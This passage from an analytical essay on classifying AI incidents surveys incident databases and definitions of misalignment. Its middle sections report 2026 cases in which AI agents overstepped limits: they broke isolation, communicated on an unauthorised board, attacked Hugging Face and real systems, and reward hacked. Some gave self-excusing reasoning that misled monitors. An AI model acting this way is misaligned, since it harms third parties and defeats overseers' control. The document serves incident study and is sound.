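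Early reports can also mislead. Someone classifying the Tempe crash from the first commentary would have blamed the car's vision system and missed the suppressed braking and poor supervision.

Incidents involving AI agents are harder to analyse because the relevant details may be buried in a long series of actions. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, divide possible causes into three groups. System factors come from how developers built the agent, such as its training data or reward. Contextual factors come from the task and surroundings, such as a web page with hidden malicious instructions. Cognitive errors are the agent's own mistakes in observing, understanding, deciding or acting. Investigators need the agent's activity logs, system documentation and details of its tools to tell these causes apart. Public databases usually lack this information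 because reporting is voluntary and the material is sensitive.

Ezell and colleagues allow a wrong reward to count as a system factor, a contextual factor or both, since developers might redesign the reward or explain the task better. Access to internal data doesn't guarantee that developers can find the cause of a failure. After an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering in April 2025, OpenAI could say only that the combination of several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, "may have played a part".

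A successful repair could provide a clue, as the new target for the health-care score did, but news reports rarely describe such repairs. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract the responses reported in 9,705 entries from the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC repository and the OECD's monitor. They had to add classes for restrictions, legal action, financial remedies and denial to an existing taxonomy of safety measures, and these accounted for 37% to 42% of the labels in each collection. They point out that lawsuits and public statements attract coverage, while retraining and other engineering fixes usually stay internal.

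The figures are based on one article per entry, so they miss any repair reported only in a later article. In a check by a second language model, 87% of the extracted responses were faithful to the article. Most of the errors left out a hedge or an attribution, for instance by recording a company's claim about what it had done as fact.

### Which harms reach a database

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between a harm and a database entry. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise AI as its source and make a record. The record has to reach a person who reports it, the database has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition.

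Small differences at each stage add up quickly. In an invented example, suppose that a fatal robotaxi crash has a 90% chance of passing each filter, and that a biased credit score has a 50% chance. The chances of passing all six are

$$0.9^6 \approx 0.53 \quad \text{and} \quad 0.5^6 \approx 0.016$$

If 100 crashes and 100 biased credit scores occurred, the database would include 53 of the crashes but only one or two of the biased scores, or about 34 times as many crashes as biased scores.

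The real probabilities are unknown, but a crash is plausibly more likely to be recorded than a biased decision. A crash has a time, a place and a victim, and the police attend. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people in certain postcodes. No applicant can afford to pursue the case, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern. They think bias that leads to a lawsuit has a moderate chance of entering a database.

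A victim of bias may not know there is anything to report. A Black patient whom the health-care score passed over would have had no way to see that equally ill white patients scored higher. A database of individual events is poorly suited to recording harm that is visible only in comparisons between groups. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* acknowledges a related gap in its severity scale, which rates single incidents and so misses harm that builds up over many events.

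Where contributors live and what editors look for also affect the records. McGregor (2021), in *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents*, warned that most records came from the English-speaking world and that large American technology companies were over-represented. Editors have since broadened the coverage. Atherton (2026) reports that the 148 incident numbers added between May and July 2026 included a concentrated group from Kosovo, after more systematic searches. This concentration provides little evidence about whether AI is more harmful in Kosovo than elsewhere.

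### From counts to rates

Even a complete count of incidents wouldn't show whether AI systems were becoming more dangerous, because people are also using them more. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that reports of incidents in the AI Incident Database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. According to the OECD's figures, however, incidents have fallen over time as a share of all AI news. Both could happen if AI use and coverage of AI grew faster than harm.

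Mengesha and colleagues borrow a remedy from epidemiology and divide harm by exposure, the number of opportunities for harm. An analyst first defines who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which harmful event to count, and over what period. The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods. If exposure rises, the problem is "escalating" when harm per exposure also rises and "mitigating" when it falls. If exposure falls, the problem is "concentrating" when harm per exposure rises and "receding" when it also falls. If the data can't support an estimate, the analyst declines to classify the problem.

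They tried this on US conversations in which people sought a chatbot's support with suicidal thoughts or self-harm:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% |

Harm rose by two thirds, but the share of conversations with a harmful response fell by nearly half, so the trend counts as mitigating. A simulation that allowed for uncertainty in the estimates gave that result 59% of the time and could not classify the trend another 32% of the time.

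The absolute numbers are less reliable than the direction. The researchers took the rate of harmful responses largely from OpenAI's tests on challenging conversations and applied it to every chatbot and every relevant conversation, though ordinary conversations may go wrong less often. Still, the gap between these millions and the handful of individual cases in the databases suggests that the news covers little of this harm.

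The same method could compare bias with other failures. For a welfare model, we could measure what share of the honest claimants it scores each year are wrongly flagged. Amsterdam could calculate this for its own pilot, but no one could calculate it from news reports, which include neither the number wrongly flagged nor the number scored. The method also works badly for misuse. Mengesha and colleagues couldn't classify cyberattacks or deepfake scams, because attackers don't report how often they try.

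### Failures between people and agents

Wang and colleagues used incident records to identify types of failure, not to estimate how often they occur. They searched 3,754 records from the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository for AI agents by product name, tag and title. They defined an agent broadly enough to include chatbots. They then removed duplicates and cases that didn't arise from interaction between an agent and the people using or encountering it, which left 695 incidents from 2016 to 2026.

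Two researchers described what had broken down in a random 200 of these, grouped similar descriptions into types, and revised the types until they fitted. They ended with 12, and an incident could belong to several. They also recorded whether the agent had low autonomy, with a person involved at each step, or high autonomy, as in 242 of the 695 incidents. These are five of the types:

| Type of failure | Incidents | Of which high autonomy |
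|---|---|---|
| The agent goes beyond what the user asked | 261 | 91 |
| Users can't tell where information came from | 224 | 40 |
| Nobody notices an error before it has effects | 152 | 38 |
| People see the problem too late to stop it | 60 | 54 |
| Users come to depend on the agent | 54 | 5 |

All 12 types occurred at both levels of autonomy, but in different forms. When a chatbot invents a newspaper article, a reader can still check it, but one coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds, which left no time to intervene.

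The types group some accidents with some cases of bias. An Asian student asked an image tool to make her portrait look more professional, and it lightened her skin and gave her blue eyes. A journalist asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. Wang and colleagues classify both as going beyond the request. This fairly describes what the users experienced, but the two failures likely need different fixes. A confirmation step or narrower permissions could have prevented the egg purchase, but a confirmation step would not have changed how the image tool makes a face look professional.

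Wang and colleagues conclude that how much an agent does between human interventions often matters more than the model's competence. Their examples support this for many cases, but they excluded failures that didn't arise between agents and people, which favours the conclusion. When they checked 280 of the 2,775 records their search had passed over, they found 23 that belonged in the study, which suggests they missed about 230 incidents in all. Those 23 fitted the existing types, so the omission affects the counts more than the list of types.

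### What the records can establish about common causes

The records are good evidence that a type of failure happens outside the laboratory, and they give investigators cases to follow up. They can also reveal weaknesses in supervision that different failures share, because people outside a company can often see these weaknesses. In 152 of Wang and colleagues' incidents, nobody noticed an error in time. Better monitoring might have limited the harm in many of these cases but, as in the benefits case, the lack of monitoring doesn't explain why the system made the error.

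An investigator looking for a shared technical cause would have to know what each system was trained or instructed to achieve. GMF comes closest to recording this with its field for a system's goal, but that field holds the general purpose, such as translation or face recognition, which is nearer to the intended objective than to the stated one. For the health-care score, a coder could correctly enter "finding patients who need extra care" without learning that the software was predicting cost. Without the stated objective, nobody can apply the full-achievement test or work out from these records what share of incidents came from a wrong objective.

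## Are the AI agent incidents of 2026 accidents, misspecified tasks or misalignment?

Several 2026 incidents are much better documented than most database entries because the developers published details of their AI agents' tasks and actions, along with much of the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked.

### A catalogue of behaviour

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects cases in which an AI agent clearly acted against its user's intention. It listed 44 incidents in mid-2026. The catalogue began as part of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined whether agents inside four AI companies could start operating without human knowledge or permission.

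METR gives each incident two scores. Overreach measures how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, and deception measures what it did to avoid detection or hide its actions. Each score has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. The lowest tier covers agents that stayed within the bounds of the task, and the highest covers agents that resisted an active investigation or an attempt to shut them down. Twenty-five incidents involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent's deception could have fooled a user who looked more closely, but no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence in its logs.

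Neither score measures how much harm an incident did. An agent that copies an answer during a closed test can enter METR's catalogue even if it hurts nobody, whereas the AI Incident Database requires an alleged harm or near harm. An agent that faithfully carries out a fraudster's instructions belongs in the database but not in the catalogue. Sorting incidents by what the agent did lets researchers record dangerous behaviour before it harms anyone.

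The catalogue also can't show how often agents misbehave. Eighteen incidents came from METR's own tests, where it found more than 100 cheating solutions and kept only the most interesting. Another 21 came from Anthropic's published reports on its models, so a company that discloses more will appear more often.

Even this behavioural standard requires the agent to know that it is overreaching. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog uses a narrower term, "agentic misalignment", for a model that acts on its own motivation against a user's instructions, for example to protect another model. An agent that cheats only to finish its user's task would meet METR's standard but might not count as agentically misaligned.

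### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent has to use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a piece of secret data. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work separately and without internet access.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents communicated through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and most or all of the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

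Many of these agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible, because the flaw they were supposed to use couldn't give them the data. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its programs have this problem. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

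The agents were trying to get a passing score. Many already had the right answer by an unintended route, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. METR interprets the attack on Hugging Face as mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI hadn't implemented that check, so the attack didn't improve the agents' scores.

The instructions clearly restricted agents to the intended flaw, and the agents' reasoning often acknowledged that the attack was not allowed. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few agents refused to take part. But of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in. METR found no agent that tried to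 alert a human.

The safeguards failed too. The agents broke out of their isolation, and OpenAI wasn't running its monitors of agents' reasoning on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. An internal team had noticed message-board activity and unauthorised internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July didn't know about the message board.

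### Four diagnoses

OpenAI's first public statement treated the incident largely as a security failure. Lewis Silkin's *Houdini meet AI agents* (2026), a law firm's commentary, quotes the company's promise to strengthen "containment, monitoring, access controls, and evaluation practices". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focused on the company's failure to notice or act on several warnings. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) focused on the tasks, reporting that the models had concluded some were impossible and that this appears to have motivated the cheating.

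Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* mentions the view that OpenAI botched its test environment, but argues that describing the event as anything other than a misaligned AI going rogue misses the point. By late August, OpenAI had accepted parts of all four diagnoses. It identified four patterns of misaligned behaviour: reward hacking, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another.

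| Diagnosis | Who gives it | Remedy | What the remedy would leave in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badly set task | METR, Fortune, OpenAI | Check that tasks can be solved, and let agents stop safely | Agents willing to break clear rules when stuck |
| Misaligned behaviour | Astral Codex Ten, OpenAI | Train agents to stay within their permissions and distrust unauthorised instructions | Weak isolation |
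| Security failure | Lewis Silkin, OpenAI | Isolate agents better and monitor them continuously | Agents that try to get out |
| Organisational failure | Axios, OpenAI | Decide who must respond to a warning and who can stop a test | The behaviour that sets off the warning |

Better isolation would probably have prevented this attack, but weak isolation doesn't explain why some agents joined it while others with similar opportunities refused. The model's inclinations don't explain everything either, because the same model can be much safer in one setting than in another. OpenAI later measured how readily a model would compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that running it with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could reduce this tendency more than a hundredfold.

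The LessWrong post *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticizes OpenAI for treating the problem as mostly prosaic. OpenAI's remedies include both training changes and tighter security, so the disagreement is partly about whether such measures can be enough for agents that knowingly break rules.

### Which objective was at fault?

The agents had several stated objectives, and the full-achievement test gives a different result for each.

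The written instruction was to use the specified flaw to retrieve the data. An agent that fully achieved this would have had no reason to attack Hugging Face, so by the test the instruction wasn't at fault. But when a task is impossible, we can imagine success only by imagining a different program, so it is more useful to ask what an agent should do when it can't succeed. OpenAI says it is expanding the use of graders that reward models for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

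The objective was misspecified, because the scorer would have accepted a right answer even if an agent had cheated to get it. But this doesn't explain the attack, since agents could have received full marks without accessing Hugging Face, and they were trying to satisfy a stricter scorer that didn't exist.

The reward in training is a more likely source. OpenAI found that one agent, asked to recreate a piece of software, had broken into the original, copied it and received a high reward. Complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. By the test, a reward that reinforces such copying is at fault. Still, OpenAI says only that reinforcing this behaviour "may have contributed" to what happened in July, and METR's investigation didn't cover training.

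Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment that varied the training. Researchers trained a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating, then put it in simulations based partly on the Hugging Face incident. It broke out of its simulated test environment and attacked other simulated systems. Before this training, the model didn't misbehave to the same degree. This agrees with earlier laboratory evidence that learning to hack rewards can lead to other bad behaviour, although the experiment used a different company's model from the incident and involved no real systems.

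The message board may have had another origin. OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication developed from training in which agents were supposed to work together. If so, the agents repeated behaviour that was right in training in a setting where it was wrong, which is closer to goal misgeneralisation than to a misspecified reward.

### Misunderstanding or wrong goal?

The behaviour of Anthropic's models was more excusable. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts wrongly stated that the models had no internet access. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the error to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. The prompts also didn't specify which systems the models were allowed to attack.

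Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents in July and called them closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to believe that their targets were simulated. In September it withdrew that interpretation and said the incidents showed two forms of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is doing, and the other was recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* stays closer to the July view, that the model believed false information from its environment.

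The same attack could come from a false belief or from too little concern about harm. Suppose a model thinks there is a probability $p$ that its target is real. It values solving the task at $g$ and would count an attack on a real target as a loss of $h$. If it weighs the two, it attacks when $g > ph$, or

$$p < \frac{g}{h}$$

A cautious model might stop once the probability that the target is real exceeds 0.05, and a reckless one only once it exceeds 0.95. Both attack if the evidence makes it nearly certain that the target is simulated, and both stop if the evidence shows that it is real. We can tell them apart only by giving them evidence that leaves some doubt.

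Anthropic didn't use this formula, but its researchers ran an experiment of this kind on Claude Mythos 5, which had uploaded a malicious software package that 15 outside systems then installed. They restarted the model from points before the upload and added signs that the internet was real. From one of these points, the signs raised the share of runs in which the model said its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it acted outside the test environment in about 45% of runs with or without them. When told outright in a message that the system was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so. This looks more like a high threshold for holding back than a simple misunderstanding.

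The other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was allowed to attack, because the company had the same name as the fictional target in the exercise. Clues that nobody had authorised the attack made the model much less likely to proceed. Its mistake was largely about permission, though it was reckless not to check. An internal research model wrongly concluded that it was on a replica of the internet, then stopped attacking when it realised its mistake. In most reruns it carried on, so the original decision to stop may have been luck.

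Some results fit neither explanation well. Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90% of runs when the latest message reminded it that only the named systems were in scope, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since the reminder. If the model simply hadn't known the rule, the reminder should have worked in both cases, and if it had been firmly set on a forbidden goal, the reminder should have failed in both. Anthropic suspects that the model's recent activity made it more likely to continue.

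These experiments have limits. The researchers reran parts of each attempt, so harmful actions already in the record may have made further ones more likely. They also relied heavily on language models to classify the results.

### What stated reasoning can show

Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. To check whether it could have recognized that the outside systems were real, Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the responses it had received from those systems, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of the responses likely to have come from real systems. In the original run, the model clearly treated the evidence as a sign that it was on the real internet in only about 1% of its actions.

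The model also admitted possible real-world harm more often when told that its answer would stay private (27% of the time) than when asked normally (13%). At least some of its statements therefore did not reliably indicate what it would say in other circumstances, let alone what it believed.

An agent's statement that excuses its action deserves less trust than one that condemns it. If an agent writes that an attack is unauthorised and then carries it out, it probably knew the rule. If it writes that the target is simulated, it may be mistaken, or it may have reached a convenient conclusion. Such statements can also mislead automated monitors. When OpenAI tested its monitors afterwards, they were very effective at flagging its agents' behaviour, but one of Anthropic's new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the targets weren't real.

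The transcripts were so long that METR's investigators delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They found that it often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent it was reviewing, so their report may be too charitable to the agents.

Even honest reasoning can't show how a model came to behave as it does. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models, interview staff and search the training data. Ideally, researchers would also retrain models without parts of that data to see what changes. METR couldn't run the main model in the Hugging Face case because OpenAI had deactivated it. Anthropic searched its own training data and found no single root cause for the biased reasoning.

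### A false tip about a murder

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases where Claude worked around a restriction to reach data or get past a tool's limits, and others where it submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have. Anthropic says these cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than those in its September assessment.

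In one incident, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had been assigned to make up example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carry them out (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The model filled in a form indicating that it might have information about one of the killings (Anderson, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). Anthropic told the police 81 days later, on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026).

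This task was badly specified according to the full-achievement test, because a model could complete it perfectly and still mislead the police. Sending a tip is an obvious example of something to do on a page that asks for tips. A sensible person would have known not to do it, but the reported instruction did not rule it out.

Anderson also describes a case in which a model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission. If its instructions told it to stop there, they weren't at fault, because following them would have prevented the harm. In both cases the model sent a form it shouldn't have, but preventing the first would take a better task, while preventing the second would take a model that follows its instructions more reliably.

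Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). This prevents both kinds of error from reaching real websites during those tests, whatever caused them.

### When several labels are right

In its August post, Anthropic describes its July incidents as both a failure of operational security and two alignment problems. These labels are compatible because the first describes the barrier that failed and the others describe how the models behaved. The Hugging Face attack can likewise involve badly set tasks, misaligned behaviour, weak security and a slow organisation, just as an inattentive operator and suppressed braking both contributed to the crash in Tempe.

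The attack was also an accident in the wider sense, because no person intended it. The narrower definition in *The AI Risk Spectrum* would exclude it, because many of the agents knew they were out of bounds. If we also counted the agents' aims as intentions, the attack would be deliberate.

Labels compete when they give different answers to the same question. Mythos 5 may have attacked because it thought its targets were simulated, or it may have been willing to attack even if they were probably real. Evidence for one explanation counts against the other, and the remedy depends on which is right. Anthropic now recommends that prompts say "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access", because an instruction still applies if the environment turns out to be online. That should help a model that has misunderstood its situation, but it will help less with a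 model that stops following a rule after three more turns of its own work.

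## Does "value misalignment" cover all three?

OpenAI now describes the behaviour of its agents in July 2026 as misaligned. Some researchers use the word much more widely, for crashes and discrimination as well as for systems that break their instructions. Defining value misalignment as a gap between what AI systems do and what people want doesn't settle which failures the term covers. That depends on whose wishes count, and on whether the gap must lie in the system's goal or can lie anywhere in its behaviour.

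### Contracts with gaps

One argument for the wide use compares an AI system to a worker under contract. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield start from the ideal of a complete contract, which would match the worker's interests to the employer's by setting the worker's reward for every action in every possible situation. Nobody can write such a contract, because people can't foresee every situation, drafting takes time, and a court can't check every term. Even a contract that looks complete has gaps. Their example is an order for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday at $200, which doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop or a delivery of rotten peas.

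Reward functions have gaps for similar reasons. Designers don't think of everything, a fuller reward costs more to build, and nobody yet knows how to teach a machine some goals. Designers may also deliberately release a system with an unfinished reward and plan to revise it later, as parties to a contract may plan to renegotiate. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

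Human contracts work despite their gaps because law and custom fill them. A worker paid for each box carried across a room will walk around a vase in the way, even if the contract doesn't mention vases, because breaking it could mean paying for it, losing the job or feeling ashamed. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock the vase over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suspect that any robust solution will need machines that can consult such outside norms. A fixed list of values wouldn't be enough, because the right action depends on the setting. If the boxes hold equipment that trauma patients urgently need, the vase doesn't matter, unless the patients believe that it is sacred and that breaking it will make them worse.

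Unfairness fits this account well. An employer wants software that selects applicants by ability and not by sex or race, but the objective captures only part of that. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also discuss Google's photo software, which labelled Black people as gorillas. They suggest that such software might do better if its reward also included effects on advertising revenue, recruitment and publicity, since the offensive labels probably hurt Google in all three areas.

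But this remedy works only if somebody notices the harm and can make the company pay for it. The patients whom the health-care score passed over had no way to notice it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that even a perfect market gives little weight to people who start with little. Their analogy explains why unfair objectives are common, but a system that served all its owner's interests could still be unfair.

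"Value misalignment" fits accidents less well. One worker might ignore the vase because the contract doesn't cover it, while another tries to avoid it and trips. Adding a clause about vases would help only with the first worker. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call an AI misaligned if it acts on a reward function that differs from "the true welfare of relevant humans", which would include a robot that behaved like the first worker. But they also count harm from differences between training and use as an alignment problem, and such harm can occur even when the objective is sound, as it did in the invented benefits office. Much of what went wrong in Tempe was closer to the second worker's trip, because Uber's software was supposed to predict the woman's path and predicted it incorrectly.

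### The values of society

Gabriel and Ghazavi judge "social value misalignment" by what society requires, regardless of what the owner wants. They stress that older technologies raise the same concern, and cite Langdon Winner's account of Robert Moses, whose low bridges in New York limited public transport from poorer, mostly non-white neighbourhoods to wealthier public spaces. On that account, the bridges did what their designer wanted. A system can therefore be socially misaligned even when it works perfectly and satisfies its owner, so the term suits the Dutch childcare-benefits affair.

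Most technical work on alignment considers one person and one machine, but public systems affect many people who disagree. Gabriel and Ghazavi propose that such systems embody principles that the people affected widely endorse. Counting preferences may not be enough to find those principles. In the Moral Machine experiment, millions of people judged whom a self-driving car should save, and respondents in poorer countries tended to give more weight to the lives of high-status people. Gabriel and Ghazavi note that widely held views like this can be hard to justify.

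Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem* (2020) treats biased systems and misspecified objectives as parts of one story. It moves from the COMPAS dispute and opaque neural networks to research on rewards, and then to machines that learn by imitating people or inferring what people want. *The sociolinguistic foundations of language modeling* similarly presents social bias in language models, and the difficulty of adapting a model to a different kind of language, as forms of the general problem of making AI behave as society expects.

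The shared account is useful because both fields often deal with faulty proxies. But society's values are hard to use as the standard, as the COMPAS dispute shows. When two standards of fairness conflict and many people endorse both, almost any imperfect score is misaligned with some widely held value, whatever its developer does.

### The goals of the designer

The philosopher Leonard Dung uses a narrower standard in *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks* (2023). Dung calls a system misaligned if it doesn't pursue the goals its designers want it to pursue. A system has a goal, in this modest sense, if attributing that goal to it helps us predict, understand or control its behaviour. Whether the designers' goals are good is a separate, ethical question.

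Bad results alone don't make a system misaligned on this account. A simple chess program that loses to mediocre players may be trying to win and just be bad at chess. Dung offers three signs that the goal is at fault instead:

- The desired behaviour is no harder than what the system already does. Finishing a boat race is easier than finding the exact loop that collects the most points.
- More capable systems behave worse because of their greater ability. A weaker agent might never find the loop and would just race.
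- For language models, a small change in the prompt produces the desired behaviour, which suggests that the model already had the ability.

Dung counts both the boat and the false or racist answers of early ChatGPT as misaligned by these signs. The argument is convincing for the boat but weaker for false answers, because a better answer to a new prompt may mean that the prompt helped the model do something it couldn't do before. When users ask a model to work through a problem step by step, for example, it can use its intermediate results to reach the answer.

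The second sign separates some of the other cases much as the full-achievement test does. The health-care score had the wrong goal, while face analysis and the driving software's predictions in Tempe look like failures of capability. Dung contrasts misalignment with accidents and misuse, the usual sources of harm from other technologies, and doesn't claim to cover every failure.

Defining misalignment by the designer's goals also makes some harmful systems hard to classify. Suppose a social media company trains a system to maximise clicks, and the system learns to push users towards extreme views because this makes their clicks easier to predict. Dung treats this as a possible case of misalignment if the company wanted users to enjoy what they saw. If the company wanted only clicks, the system would be aligned with its designers even though it did the same damage.

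### Delegation and missing information

LaCroix makes room for accidents by changing the definition. The value alignment problem, in this account, comes from delegation, in which a person or organisation (the principal) gives a task to an AI system (the agent). It can arise in either of two conditions:

- the agent's objective differs from the principal's true objective; or
- the principal and the agent have different information.

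The second condition, that one side lacks information the other has, comes from economics. Delegation can then fail even if both sides want the same thing. A gardener who shares your taste may still dig up a rare plant because only you know what it is. Economists distinguish several kinds of missing information. An employer may not know what a worker is like before hiring, may be unable to see what the worker does afterwards, or may see it but be unable to prove it to a court. LaCroix finds parallels in neural networks that nobody can interpret, learning that nobody can fully observe, and output that nobody can check.

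LaCroix then describes misalignment along three axes. The objectives axis concerns how well the system's objective captures what the principal wants. The information axis concerns how well people can understand, observe and check the system, and it includes distribution shift, unsafe exploration and weak oversight. The principals axis concerns whose interests count. Here LaCroix distinguishes "shareholders", who build, run or profit from a system, from "stakeholders", whom it affects. The patients were stakeholders in the health-care score.

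Accidents fall under the information axis. The benefits office didn't know that its model had started to flag honest people with several jobs, and the operator in Tempe got no warning that the software was holding back the brakes. But an information gap is a poor test of whether a failure counts as misalignment. For example, a warehouse robot might drop one parcel in 200 because its gripper slips on wet cardboard. As long as the owner doesn't know this, the second condition holds. If the owner then learns the cause from the logs but decides that a better gripper would cost too much, the information gap is gone, even though the robot still drops parcels at the same rate.

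The second condition therefore covers an ordinary mechanical fault if the owner doesn't know about it. It also applies to nearly every use of AI, because owners rarely know everything about their systems. LaCroix writes only that a problem "can arise" in these conditions, which is reasonable but doesn't settle which of the resulting failures are misalignment. Ignorance often explains why a fault surprised people or lasted so long, but not why the system had it.

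LaCroix treats value alignment as a class of problems and doesn't look for a single cause. In this account, a system is always aligned to some degree and relative to somebody, and reducing misalignment on one axis may not reduce it on the others. The axes therefore restore much of the division that the common term was supposed to remove. Misspecified objectives belong on the first axis and many accidents on the second, while bias can appear on any of them. All these failures involve a task that somebody delegated to a machine, and LaCroix concludes that institutions have to manage the consequences.

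### How far the term stretches

Some recent work applies the term to ordinary failures. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) describes a robot that plans correctly to pick up a bag of crisps but crushes them by gripping too hard. The paper calls this "action misalignment" because the movement goes against what people prefer. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) calls an AI system misaligned if it showed traits that workers wouldn't have wanted for the task, such as being too imaginative when they preferred a practical system.

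Others distinguish misalignment from breakdowns. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) divides malfunctions into misalignment and "pure malfunction", which includes reliability problems. Hägele and colleagues associate misalignment only with consistent error.

The difference matters when people use present failures to predict future ones. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) examines an argument that humans will lose power because misaligned AI is likely to be deployed. Common definitions of misalignment require only that a system's goals or behaviour are unintended or undesirable. The paper replies that the argument needs a much stronger kind of misalignment, in which the system either cares far less than it should about taking power from people or values some achievable goal so highly that the goal outweighs any such concern. A robot that crushes crisps may be misaligned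 under the common definitions, but it is not evidence of this stronger kind. A wide definition therefore makes it easy to show that misaligned AI exists, but showing this gives little support to a prediction of catastrophe.

### Can anyone test for misalignment?

A wide definition of misalignment also risks explaining every failure after the fact. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) distinguishes departures from a specified target from harmful results. Nobody can observe an intention directly, and "intention" can mean an instruction, a broader goal, an expected result or something the user would have approved of. Unless we settle beforehand which one we mean, we can call almost any harm "unintended" afterwards, and no evidence could disprove that misalignment caused it.

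Großmann imagines that an AI system had invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. The system might have counted as aligned by the knowledge and intentions of the time. If Transformers later caused severe harm, a test based on results would classify the system as misaligned in retrospect, though nothing about it had changed. Großmann compares this to negligence law, where courts judge people by what they could have known when they acted. An aligned system can also cause harm by accident, and a misaligned one can be harmless, so harm alone doesn't show whether a system is misaligned.

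We can meet much of this objection by setting the target in advance, as Großmann recommends. Before buying any software, a hospital could write down that equally ill patients should receive equal scores on average. It could then measure illness separately and compare the scores to decide whether the software passes. The agents of July 2026 already had a written target, which restricted them to one flaw in one program, and they departed from it whether or not they hurt anybody.

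Fixing the target in advance doesn't stop the outcome from affecting how the system is judged. The study of workplace incidents collected workers' preferences first, so these didn't depend on the outcome. But it then gave a language model news reports of each incident and asked which traits the AI had shown, so the evidence about the system did depend on the outcome. A news story about a chatbot that invented a court case will make the chatbot look too imaginative.

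Choosing a target also involves a judgement about values. Großmann gives the example of researchers who tried to remove bias from software that represents words by their associations. They removed the association between "receptionist" and women but kept the one between "queen" and women, so they had to decide which associations were stereotypes. Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling have proposed choosing principles through a fair process, so that people would not need to share the same values. Großmann replies that people would then have to agree on what makes a process fair. LaCroix adds that even if they agreed, the objective could be a poor proxy and the system could be impossible to check.

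A target fixed in advance still doesn't separate misalignment from a breakdown. "The car must not hit a pedestrian" is a clear target, and the Uber car failed to meet it, as a car with worn brakes might. To exclude the worn brakes, we also need something like Dung's distinction between a wrong goal and a lack of capability. With both conditions, people can test for misalignment, at least roughly, but the concept leaves out many accidents and some cases of bias.

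### Aims that conflict

Even a testable concept may combine aims that work against each other. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, identify three uses of "AI alignment":

| Aim | What should be aligned | With what |
|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | Behaviour that developers can measure locally | The developers' intentions |
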